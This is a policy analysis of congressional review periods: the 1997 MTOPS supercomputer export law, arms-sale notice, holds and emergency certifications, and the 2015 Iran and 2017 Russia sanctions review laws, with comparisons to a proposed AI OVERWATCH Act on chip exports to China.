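In 1997 Congress required the president to report to four committees, and then wait 180 days, before relaxing a limit on exports of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised the limit five times between 1999 and 2002. The wait did not stop any of the increases, and there is little sign that it made them smaller. It also caused less delay than it appeared to, because the law did not cover the limit that mattered most to exporters. Another part of the law, which let government departments object to individual sales, had more visible effects.

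### What the 1997 law required

The export rules of the time measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The score was based on the computer's design, not on how fast it ran real programs. A computer with one 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon processor scored 1,283 MTOPS, and a computer with eight scored 8,983, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999).

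From January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 contained close allies, and Tier 2 contained countries that posed little risk. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries that worried officials because of weapons proliferation or other security risks, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The United States allowed almost no computer exports to Tier 4, which contained states that supported terrorism. A civilian buyer in Tier 3 could receive a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000.

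Some computers reached military users anyway. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report. Congress tightened the rules for Tier 3 in its defence act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. Sections 1211 to 1215 of the act appear in a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. They created a check on individual sales:

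1. An exporter told Commerce that it planned to send a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
2. Within 24 hours, Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. Any of these bodies, or Commerce itself, could object in writing within 10 days.
4. If one of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. If none did, it could ship the computer.

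Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, warned that this check could create "a bureaucratic logjam", according to *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that opposes weapons proliferation. The group replied that, by Commerce's own testimony, American companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. Berger turned out to be closer on the volume, as the government received 3,764 notices between February 1998 and September 2000, or about 27 a week, according to GAO's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin 2001).

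To raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, the president had to report to the Senate Banking and Armed Services committees and the House International Relations (now Foreign Affairs) and Armed Services committees. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect US national security. The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report. Congress gave itself no special procedure for rejecting the new level.

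In October 2000 Congress cut the wait for later changes to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the wait had been 120 days, but Commerce's rules of 1999 and 2000 all applied a 180-day wait to a change of level. The 120-day wait applied to removing a country from Tier 3.

### Five increases in under three years

Exporters to Tier 3 countries faced two limits on computer speed. They had to give 10 days' notice before exporting a computer above the notice limit, and they needed a licence for one above the licence limit even if no department objected. Congress had made the president wait before raising the notice limit, but Commerce could raise the licence limit as soon as it published a rule. The table gives both limits in MTOPS, with the date each increase took effect.

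| Announced | Licence limit | Notice limit | Main justification | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 7,000 to 12,300 for civilian buyers (3 August 1999) | 2,000 to 6,500 (23 January 2000) | Computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control | Two Senate subcommittee chairmen asked GAO to review the report |
| 1 February 2000 | 12,300 to 20,000 for civilian buyers (10 March 2000) | 6,500 to 12,500 (14 August 2000) | Wide availability up to 12,500 MTOPS | The Senate Armed Services chairman received a critical GAO review |
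| 3 August 2000 | 20,000 to 28,000 for all buyers (13 October 2000) | 12,500 to 28,000 (26 February 2001) | Wide availability up to 28,000 MTOPS | The same GAO review; Congress shortened later waits to 60 days |
| 10 January 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 (19 January 2001) | 28,000 to 85,000 (20 March 2001) | Buyers could link many small computers into a fast system | A Senate committee held a hearing in March |
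| 2 January 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 (5 March 2002) | 85,000 to 190,000 (5 March 2002) | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available | GAO criticised the report in August; the House refused to repeal the law in 2003 |

In July 1999, a supplier needed a licence to sell a 10,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank. Clinton sent his report to Congress on 26 July. Eight days later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the licence limit to 12,300 MTOPS, so the supplier no longer needed a licence but still had to give notice and wait 10 days. In August 2000, the Bureau ended that requirement for computers of this speed by raising the notice limit to 12,500 MTOPS.

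The 180-day wait had more effect on military buyers, at least at first. In 1999 and early 2000, Commerce tied their licence limit to the notice limit, so the licence limit did not rise until each wait ended. Then the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The licence limit for military buyers rose from 12,500 to 28,000 on 13 October 2000, although the wait to raise the notice limit had more than four months left. Sales for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work still required a licence, whatever the computer's speed.

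The 2002 increase is the only one in which the licence limit for civilian buyers also appears to have been delayed. The increase took effect about two months after Bush announced it, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) published the final rule on 8 March. By then the two limits were equal, so Commerce may have raised them together once the 60 days had passed.

### Was the delay costly?

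Computers improved so quickly that the notice limit was out of date almost as soon as it rose. It reached 6,500 on 23 January 2000, and nine days later Clinton announced an increase to 12,500. By the time the limit reached 12,500 in August, he had already announced the next increase, to 28,000.

A 180-day wait was long enough for new computers to become ordinary. By October 1999, during the first wait, Motorola and AMD were selling single processors that scored 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS. A computer with only one of these chips exceeded the notice limit of 2,000, so exporters had to notify the government before sending it to China. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000, and the industry expected one that scored 6,100 that autumn.

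The burden on exporters was probably modest. Commerce estimated that each notice or report under the law took 15 minutes to complete, and about 95 percent of notices did not lead to a licence application. Tier 3 countries bought only about 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997. GAO found no evidence in Clinton's 1999 report that licensing placed a significant burden on the industry.

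Even so, exporters wanted a shorter wait. At a U.S. Senate hearing before the change, a senator said that computer exporters supported the proposal to cut the 180-day waiting period but that it worried national security officials. Fast technical progress added to the pressure to shorten the wait, and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. Congress had not blocked any increase in the export limits by then.

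### How good were the justifications?

GAO reviewed all five of the president's reports and found that none fully met the law's requirements. Its staff checked each report against the three subjects Congress had listed, examined the studies behind it, and interviewed officials and computer manufacturers.

The most consistent omission was the effect on national security. Clinton's 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of what China or Russia might do with faster machines. Commerce and Defense replied that the industry's strength was a security question because the US military depended on it. That is a reasonable argument for exports, but Congress had asked specifically about foreign military uses. GAO also could not judge whether the new limits were justified, because the report called computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without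 defining either term.

The law also required the president to address every militarily significant use. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) compared the president's August 2000 report with a 1998 study that Commerce and Defense had sponsored. The study listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report mentioned 22. Defense officials said they had relied on the study because they lacked the resources to do their own review. The study acknowledged that engineers may have run some programs on a fast computer because they had one, when a slower machine would have been enough.

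GAO's 2000 review reported that people had already built systems of about 70,000 MTOPS by linking ordinary computers into clusters, so a limit of 28,000 MTOPS on single machines could not keep that much computing power from a determined buyer. The reports to Congress discussed clusters but omitted the 70,000 figure, which GAO believed would have revealed that the control system was ineffective.

Clinton's January 2001 report used clusters to justify a new limit of 85,000 MTOPS. But Westin told a Senate committee that the Defense Department did not expect other countries to build clusters that fast until nearly a year later. Computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study.

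The forecast behind the 2002 increase was wrong. Bush's report named 10 companies that would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all 10 for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. A market research firm told GAO that no manufacturer had shipped any in the first three months of the year. Commerce had relied on information from an industry coalition that had asked for the increase, and had not formally studied foreign supply. The coalition's two chairmen were Unisys's director of government affairs and the president of ITI, the trade association that now opposes the AI OVERWATCH Act.

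Commerce rejected GAO's criticism and said that it had consulted other departments, industry and foreign governments. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but argued that clusters had made effective control impossible. Defense officials disagreed with one another about that claim. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found that clusters could not match the overall performance of single high-performance computers.

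In three of the five cases, GAO gave Congress its criticism before the notice limit rose. It reported 79 days before the January 2000 increase, 70 days before the one in February 2001 and five days before the one in March 2001. All three increases took effect on schedule. In 2002, GAO reported in August, five months after the new limit took effect. The shorter waiting period had left too little time for an audit, although by GAO's timetable even 180 days would have been slightly too short.

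The law did not make the new limit depend on the quality of the report. Presidents could leave out a required subject and still raise the limit when the waiting period ended, so they had little reason to improve the next report. GAO recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department assess the security effects of these exports, and it was still asking for that assessment in 2002.

### Did the wait make the increases smaller?

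Officials do not seem to have trimmed their increases to the limits to avoid a fight with Congress. In 1999 Intel expected computers with four and eight of its newest Xeon processors to score 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000. Clinton set the limits at 6,500 and 12,300. In August 2000 he chose 28,000, when the industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. These limits were all just above the forecasts, and limits trimmed to satisfy Congress would probably have been below them.

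The wait may even have encouraged larger increases. If a new notice limit could not take effect for six months, officials had to choose one that would still make sense when it did. But Clinton had also promised to review the limits every six months, so officials would have needed to forecast about that far ahead anyway.

In a rough comparison, the licence limit for civilian buyers rose at almost the same pace before and after the waiting period changed from 180 days to 60. Under the 180-day wait, the limit rose from 12,300 in the July 1999 announcement to 28,000 in the August 2000 one, or 2.3 times as high in 13 months. Under the 60-day wait, it rose from 85,000 in January 2001 to 190,000 in January 2002, or 2.2 times as high in 12 months.

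The jump from 28,000 to 85,000 stands out, and it came less than three months after Congress shortened the wait, as one would expect if the longer wait had been restraining officials. However, Clinton had ten days left in office when he announced it, and his officials had just started to base the limit on the performance of computer clusters. Five increases are too few to separate these explanations. The National Security Council, which coordinated the reports, declined to discuss the last one with GAO, so little is publicly known about what officials thought Congress would accept.

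It is also unclear how many members wanted lower limits. Congress shortened the review period during these events, which suggests that many were comfortable with the increases. If so, these events are a weak test of whether a waiting period can influence a president, because Congress was willing to tolerate the policy.

### The check on individual sales

The 10-day check had clearer results. Of the 3,764 notices that Westin counted, 204 led Commerce to ask for a licence application. Commerce approved 39 of these applications with conditions, refused 12 and returned 153 without approving them. It returned some because of concerns about the buyer and others because information was missing, and exporters in the second group might have corrected their paperwork and tried again. Still, the check stopped or changed some sales that would otherwise have gone ahead without a licence.

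A written objection from any one of the departments forced the exporter to apply for a licence, but the four congressional committees could not stop a new limit even if they all objected. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not give committees the departments' power over individual sales either.

The check lasted only about three years in practice. In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set the notice limit and the licence limit at the same level for the first time. From 20 March, exporters needed a licence above 85,000 MTOPS and did not have to give notice of sales below that level. The statute still provided for a 10-day notice, but no sale required one. Westin said that the lower notice limit had served as a "tripwire", and that routine government review of sales below the licence limit had ended.

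### How the requirement ended

In January 2001 Clinton wanted to remove controls on computer hardware for all but a few countries. He kept a limit because the 1997 law required one, and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the law. In December 2001 American officials also cited the law when they opposed a European proposal to drop computer speed limits from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003. The law therefore helped prevent the abolition of the limits, though it did not prevent any increase in them.

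It also kept an outdated measure in use. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS did not account for how quickly a computer could retrieve data from memory or how well its parts were connected. A group of experts had found in 1997 that a computer's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two. When later criticized, Commerce replied that the statute required it to use MTOPS. The AI OVERWATCH Act could cause a similar problem by writing today's TPP formula into law.

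The strictest part of the 1997 law barred the president from removing China or Russia from Tier 3. Presidents obeyed it, but each increase in the limits made Tier 3 status less restrictive. In 2001 few buyers wanted a computer fast enough to need a licence. Commerce received only 16 licence applications that year for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved 15, including six for China.

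Presidents were still reporting under the law in February 2006, when Bush notified Congress of a further change and of Bulgaria's removal from the list of covered countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). By then the Wassenaar countries had replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the duty to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

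Congress repealed most of the 1979 export control act when it passed ECRA in 2018. Section 1211 was part of a separate defence act, and its text still appears in the U.S. Code with no note of a repeal, so the duty to report and wait may never have formally ended.

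## Can Congress stop a notified arms sale?

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding a veto. Committee leaders have had more success before formal notice, because the State Department usually waits when one of them objects, sometimes for more than a year. But no law requires it to wait, and the Trump administration went ahead despite such objections in 2019 and 2025. Presidents also used an emergency exception to the review period in every year from 2022 to 2026.

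### Which sales require notice

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, on which Mast modelled the AI OVERWATCH Act, covers two kinds of sale. In a foreign military sale, the Defense Department buys weapons and supplies them to a foreign government. In a direct commercial sale, the manufacturer sells directly to the foreign government and needs an export licence from the State Department. Chip sales are more like direct commercial sales, since Nvidia finds its own customers and then applies for a licence.

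Sales below the thresholds in the table do not require notice to Congress. The thresholds come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). "Close allies" are NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand.

| | Close allies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment, such as fighter aircraft | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defence goods and services | $100 million | $50 million |
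| Design and construction (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Review period | 15 calendar days | 30 calendar days |

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million figures in 1981. Consumer prices have more than tripled since then, so the law now covers sales that would once have been too small to need notice. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales*, the defence industry has lobbied for higher thresholds, and a House bill of May 2025, H.R. 3613, would raise the figure for major equipment to $105 million for close allies and more than double it for other countries. Under the bill, an $80.1 million sale to Greece that appeared in the Congressional Record in 2026 would probably not need notice. Senators also proposed ending notice for some exports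 to Australia and the United Kingdom, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. As of 11 November 2026, the thresholds in the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* had not changed.

The formal notice gives the country, the price and a description of the goods. For government sales, the committees can also request a statement on matters such as whether the sale would contribute to an arms race and how it would affect the balance of forces in the region. The executive must publish the unclassified part of each notice, so journalists and campaign groups can object while Congress is still reviewing the sale. Outsiders would have much less information about a chip licence.

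### From notice to veto

Suppose the State Department notifies Congress on 1 March that it plans to license $200 million of missiles for Saudi Arabia. The review period ends on 31 March, and a senator who wants to stop the sale introduces a resolution on 2 March.

1. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has ten calendar days to report on the resolution.
2. If it does not, a senator who supports the resolution can move to take it away from the committee, a step called discharge. The Senate debates the motion for at most an hour and decides it by simple majority. For government sales to close allies, a senator can do this after five days.
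3. The Senate can then debate the resolution for up to ten hours. Senators cannot amend or filibuster it.
4. In the House, the resolution gets priority on the floor only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it. The Act has no procedure for forcing the committee to do so.
5. If both chambers pass the resolution, the president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

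If the resolution has not become law by 31 March, the department can issue the licence. The 30 days continue to run during a recess.

After the review period, Congress can still stop a sale by passing an ordinary law at any time before delivery. But once the buyer has signed a contract, the US government might owe money for breaking it, and the buyer would be angrier than if Congress had objected at the start.

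### Fifty years of resolutions

Members introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and mid-2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet*. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president, and 102 were joint resolutions, which do. The number of separate disputes is smaller, because members often introduce the same resolution in both chambers or write one for each part of a package. In June 2019, for example, the Senate passed 22 resolutions in one day.

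Two disputes over Saudi Arabia show how much *INS v. Chadha* changed. In 1981 President Reagan proposed to sell the Saudis AWACS aircraft, which use a large radar to direct air battles, and other equipment. The arms law still contained a legislative veto, so a majority in each chamber could have stopped the sale without Reagan's signature. The House voted against the sale on 14 October. Reagan then made written commitments about it, and on 28 October the Senate supported him by 52 to 48. If three senators had switched sides, Congress would have blocked the sale. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that those commitments had been met.

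Congress replaced the legislative veto in the arms law with a joint resolution in February 1986. Two months later, Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 to block the sale, which would have been enough to stop it under the 1981 rules.

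Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers, the most controversial part of the sale. On 5 June, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. At least seven senators who had opposed the original sale voted to sustain the veto. Congress had forced Reagan to give up the Stingers, but the Sidewinders and Harpoons went to Saudi Arabia.

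Recent attempts have done worse. In April 2025 the Senate rejected two resolutions by Bernie Sanders against arms sales to Israel, with 15 votes in favour of each. Two more in July got 24 and 27 votes. In September 2026 a motion to advance a resolution requesting information on Israel's human rights practices failed by only 47 to 51, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Requesting information is a milder step than blocking a sale, so that vote is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

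In a 49–50 vote on 8 December 2026, the Senate rejected a measure to block a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Congress reviews such agreements under a different law from arms sales. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Defeats Bid To Block US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). If one more opponent had switched sides, the measure would have passed the Senate. It would then have needed a majority in the House and, if President Trump vetoed it, the votes of 67 senators.

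### Tiered review and informal holds

The State Department normally consults the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees before it sends formal notice. This custom dates from February 1976, when a Defense Department general promised Senator Hubert Humphrey that Congress would get classified preliminary notices. Since 2012 the State Department has called the process tiered review. The committees get 20 to 40 days to examine a proposed sale, depending on the weapon and the buyer. The formal period adds 15 or 30 days, so a sale that nobody opposes takes roughly 35 to 70 days.

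During tiered review, committee staff can question officials and ask for changes. Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that keeping these talks confidential protected US relations with the buyer. If the chair or ranking member of either committee places an informal hold, the department generally does not send formal notice, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). A hold has no time limit, so the sale stays stalled if Congress does nothing, whereas a formally notified sale goes ahead by default once the formal period ends.

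Members have changed or delayed several sales without winning a final vote. Some cases in the table involved holds, and others involved open opposition.

| Sale | What members did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft and air-defence missiles for Jordan, 1985 | Passed a law delaying the sale until March 1986 unless Jordan and Israel began direct peace talks | Reagan signed the law, then shelved the sale in early 1986 |
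| 1,600 Maverick missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1987 | Signalled that the Senate would vote against it | Reagan withdrew the proposal in June and left the Mavericks out of a later package |
| Eight F-16 fighters for Pakistan, 2016 | Objected to using US aid to pay for them | The offer expired in late May because Pakistan did not accept it |
| Lethal weapons for the Gulf states, 2017 | Bob Corker, the Republican chair of Senate Foreign Relations, placed a hold over their dispute with Qatar | Corker lifted the hold in February 2018, after about seven months |
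| F-16s for Turkey, requested in 2021 | Committee leaders objected, partly because Turkey was delaying Sweden's entry to NATO | The State Department gave formal notice on 26 January 2024, three days after Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry |

Congress was only one cause of these results. In the Turkish case, the Biden administration also wanted Sweden in NATO, and resistance in Congress helped it put pressure on Turkey. The Pakistani sale failed over money. An attempt to force a vote against it had failed in March 2016, but members could still object to the subsidy. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own funds, and Pakistan let the offer lapse. Members have no such leverage over Nvidia's sales to China, because the buyers pay for the chips themselves.

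Holds also give a few people a great deal of power. Robert Menendez led the opposition to the Turkish sale when he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In July 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes in a scheme that included helping Egypt obtain US military aid and weapons. Defence companies complain about how long review takes, and a House Foreign Affairs task force argued in 2024 that Congress took too long over a small number of sales because the thresholds had not kept up with inflation.

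### The 2019 emergency

The most detailed public evidence about holds comes from sales of weapons to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Members placed holds on many of these sales because of civilian deaths in coalition air strikes. In late March 2019, they were holding up 16 cases for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They had let other sales proceed, such as missile defences that the coalition was unlikely to use in Yemen.

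Section 36 lets the president skip the review period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale "in the national security interests of the United States". On 23 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this power, which the president had delegated to him, for 22 sales worth about $8.1 billion to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan. He cited threats from Iran. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of the 22, and six of those had been waiting for more than a year. The 15 included at least $3.8 billion in precision-guided munitions and related goods.

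The timetable raises doubts about how urgent the sales were. State Department officials were already citing Iranian threats as grounds for an emergency in April. If the department had sent formal notice at the start of that month, the 30 days would have ended before Pompeo signed the certification. When inspectors reviewed the 22 sales that autumn, the buyers had received four, and deliveries for another five would not begin until 2020 or later. These figures come from redacted passages of the review described by the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. The department replied that the most important commercial deliveries had followed almost immediately, and that the certification itself had been a valuable show of support for US partners.

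The State Department Office of Inspector General found that Pompeo had followed the law. The Act does not define "emergency", and the inspectors did not judge whether there had been one. But they found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the guided munitions.

Congress objected but could not stop the sales. On 20 June the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales, and in July the House passed three of the resolutions. Trump vetoed those three on 24 July. The Senate tried to override the vetoes five days later, but none of the attempts received even 50 votes.

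The inspectors also found that the department had continued to approve sales too small to require notice. Between January 2017 and the review in late 2019, it approved 4,221 of them to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth about $11.2 billion in total and averaging about $2.7 million each. Some were for components of the same kinds of guided munitions that members were holding up in larger sales. The department answered that it had never matched its licensing decisions to "informal, non-binding" holds. The approvals were lawful, but they meant that committee leaders could delay a large order while parts for similar weapons went through in smaller ones.

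### More emergencies and ignored holds

Emergency certifications under section 36 were rare before 2019. The table combines the uses listed by the State Department Office of Inspector General and the Congressional Research Service. The entries for May 2026 come from Legis1, a political data service that summarised an update of the Congressional Research Service list.

| Date | Buyer | Circumstances or goods |
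|---|---|---|
| 1979 | North Yemen | Fighting with South Yemen |
| 1984 | Saudi Arabia | Iran-Iraq War |
| 1990 | Saudi Arabia | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | Threats from Iran |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition, in two certifications |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for air-defence missiles, and rocket launchers |
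| February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
| March 2026 | Israel, UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, air-defence radars, missiles and aircraft support |
| May 2026 | Israel, UAE, Kuwait, Qatar | Guided rockets and air-defence systems |

Most of the recent buyers were at war or close to one, so the increase may partly reflect a more violent period. A country under missile attack has reason to want air defences within days. Emergency sales also do little damage to oversight when no committee leader objects to them. The 2019 certification stands out because most of the sales it covered were already under a hold.

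The president has a separate power to waive the arms law for up to $750 million of cash sales a year, with a limit of $500 million for any one country. To use it, the president must find that the sales are vital to US security and consult four committees first.

The administration can get past a hold without declaring an emergency by sending Congress formal notice, which starts the review period. It did this in February 2025 for weapons for Israel, despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Later that month it used an emergency certification for another sale to Israel, which avoided the formal review period as well.

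In May the administration ignored another hold by Meeks, this time on weapons for the UAE. Critics had accused the UAE of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that the US government says has committed genocide in Sudan's civil war. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called the decision to ignore the hold "a serious blow" to one of the few practical tools Congress has for influencing arms sales. In June the Senate rejected resolutions against sales to the UAE and Qatar.

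These cases suggest that the force of a hold depends on what the administration risks by ignoring it. Meeks was in the minority, and the president's party controlled both chambers. He could not schedule hearings or cut the State Department's budget, and the Senate votes showed too little support to block the sale formally. A hold by a chair such as Corker would be riskier to ignore, because the administration would need that chair's help with other business.

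### What failed votes leave out

The voting record alone cannot settle how much influence Congress has, because officials may drop or change the sales most likely to cause trouble.

Suppose officials consider 100 sales and committee leaders object to ten. Officials abandon five of the ten, alter three to meet the objections and submit the other two unchanged. Congress votes on those two and fails to block either. The public record would show 95 notified sales and no successful resolution to block one, even though the committees had stopped five sales and changed three. The record would look the same if officials had planned only those 95 sales and ignored the committees.

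The sales that come to a vote are also unusual. A resolution usually reaches the floor when committee leaders have approved the sale, or when the president wants it enough to ignore their objections. Opponents start at a disadvantage in both cases, so their failures are weak evidence about sales that the president cares about less.

Sales can also fail for reasons other than opposition in Congress. In December 2020 the Senate rejected resolutions against selling F-35 fighters and armed drones to the UAE. A year later the UAE suspended talks on the deal, after disagreeing with the United States about conditions for using the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service finds that opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales, and "may have" dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

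The Yemen cases offer better evidence because the inspectors could see the department's records. The administration wanted these 15 sales enough to declare an emergency and veto three resolutions, yet it had left six of them on hold for over a year. Holds therefore changed what officials did, at least for a time, even on sales the administration strongly favoured. The emergency certification also showed that the administration would accept only limited delay.

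### How chips differ from weapons

Commerce could copy the most useful part of this system without a new law. For commercial arms sales, the State Department sends the committees each licence application as soon as it arrives, well before formal notice. Commerce could do the same with applications to sell H200s to China, so committee leaders could object while officials were still deciding the quantity and conditions.

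Commerce would be less likely than the State Department to honour a hold. State depends on the same two committees for other laws it needs, and on Senate Foreign Relations to approve ambassadors and treaties. It also deals with the same foreign governments for decades and does not want Congress to humiliate them. A chip licence usually involves a company such as Alibaba, which Commerce has little reason to protect from embarrassment. The exception would be a sale the president had promised to Xi Jinping, but the administration would probably resist a hold on that sale most.

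The leaders of House Foreign Affairs already know how to use holds. Senate Banking's leaders would have to establish the custom of honoring holds with Commerce, probably through their influence over BIS nominees and legislation. A chair from the president's party could do that more easily than a ranking member from the other party.

Commerce has some experience with notices of this kind. Some military equipment has moved from the State Department's control list to Commerce's, and Congress kept the notice requirement for major items. Commerce must also notify Congress before it grants certain licences for semi-automatic firearms worth $4 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service. These duties come from the arms law and a specific Commerce rule, so they do not cover chips.

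The review period matters more for chips than for aircraft because chips can be delivered sooner. Fighter aircraft often take years to build, so Congress has plenty of time to pass a law or attach conditions after the 30 days end. Congress was still able to set terms for delivery of the AWACS aircraft four years after its vote on the sale. Nvidia, by contrast, could ship H200s from stock within weeks of receiving a licence.

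Delay would also cost a chip company more than it costs most arms manufacturers. An F-16 is still useful if it arrives a year late, but an H200 loses value as faster chips come out, as computers did during the 180-day waits after 1997. A hold of a few months could therefore do Nvidia a lot of harm, which would give the committee leader who placed it more bargaining power if Commerce respected it. It would also give Nvidia more reason to lobby the administration to ignore the hold.

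The AI OVERWATCH Act has no minimum order size, so it would close the gap that let the State Department approve munitions components without notifying Congress. An emergency exception modelled on section 36 would open a much larger gap. Pompeo could lawfully certify an emergency without anyone else agreeing that there was one, and a Commerce Secretary with the same power could use it during trade talks with China.

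Committees might also struggle to find out why Commerce had approved a sale. When the State Department Office of Inspector General finished its 2020 review, the department withheld significant parts of the classified annex from Congress, citing executive privilege. The annex explained the review's finding about civilian casualties, which were the main reason members had placed the holds.

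## Do review periods protect sanctions from being lifted?

Congress has twice passed laws requiring presidents to wait before easing major sanctions, on Iran in 2015 and on Russia in 2017. In the main test of each law, the president waited as required and then eased the sanctions. A majority of senators opposed the easing both times, but too few to end a filibuster. Since 2025 the Trump administration has eased other sanctions through waivers and licences that these laws do not appear to cover. Both laws apply only when a president relaxes restrictions, so officials can still impose new ones without warning.

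### The Iran agreement of 2015

In July 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. President Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty, which would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. But the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which he had signed in May, required him to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it. It also barred him from easing the sanctions that Congress had written into law until Congress's review ended. Obama accepted the Act as a compromise after threatening to veto any bill that could harm the talks, according to Ballotpedia's *Iran nuclear agreement*.

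The review normally lasted 30 days, or 60 if the agreement reached Congress between 10 July and 7 September 2015. The longer period was apparently meant to make up for the August recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. Negotiators finished on 14 July, a few days too late for the shorter review. The later texts of the AI OVERWATCH Act use the same summer dates but apply them every year.

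Republicans held 54 Senate seats, and four Democrats joined them in opposing the agreement. On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. Two more attempts, on 15 and 17 September, also fell short, at 56 to 42, so Obama never had to use his veto.

Under the review act, Obama would probably have won even without the filibuster, because he had the support of 42 senators and needed only 34 to sustain a veto. The form of review mattered a great deal, since 34 opponents could have defeated the agreement if he had submitted it as a treaty.

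House Republicans also disputed whether the review had begun. Iran had made two side agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Obama had not sent them to Congress. The House voted 245 to 186 for a resolution stating that the 60 days had therefore not started (Congressional Record, 2015). It could not enforce the resolution, and US sanctions relief took effect in January 2016. A similar dispute could arise over chips if Commerce sent Congress a certification with only a page of analysis. The committees might argue that the 30 days had not started, but Commerce could issue the licence anyway and leave them to find a remedy.

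### How section 216 works

In July 2017 Congress applied much the same design to Russia in the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA). Many members feared that President Trump would lift sanctions abruptly. Margaret Taylor, a former senior Democratic lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, recounted in *Lifting of Treasury Sanctions on Deripaska Highlights Role for Congress* (2018) that the Senate passed the bill 98 to 2 and that Trump signed it reluctantly because Congress could almost certainly have overridden a veto.

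Section 216 of the Act requires the president to send Congress a report before taking any of these steps:

- ending sanctions under CAATSA, two 2014 laws on Ukraine or certain executive orders
- waiving those sanctions for a particular person or company
- issuing a licence that "significantly alters" US foreign policy towards Russia
- restoring Russia's access to two diplomatic properties that Obama had ordered it to leave in 2016

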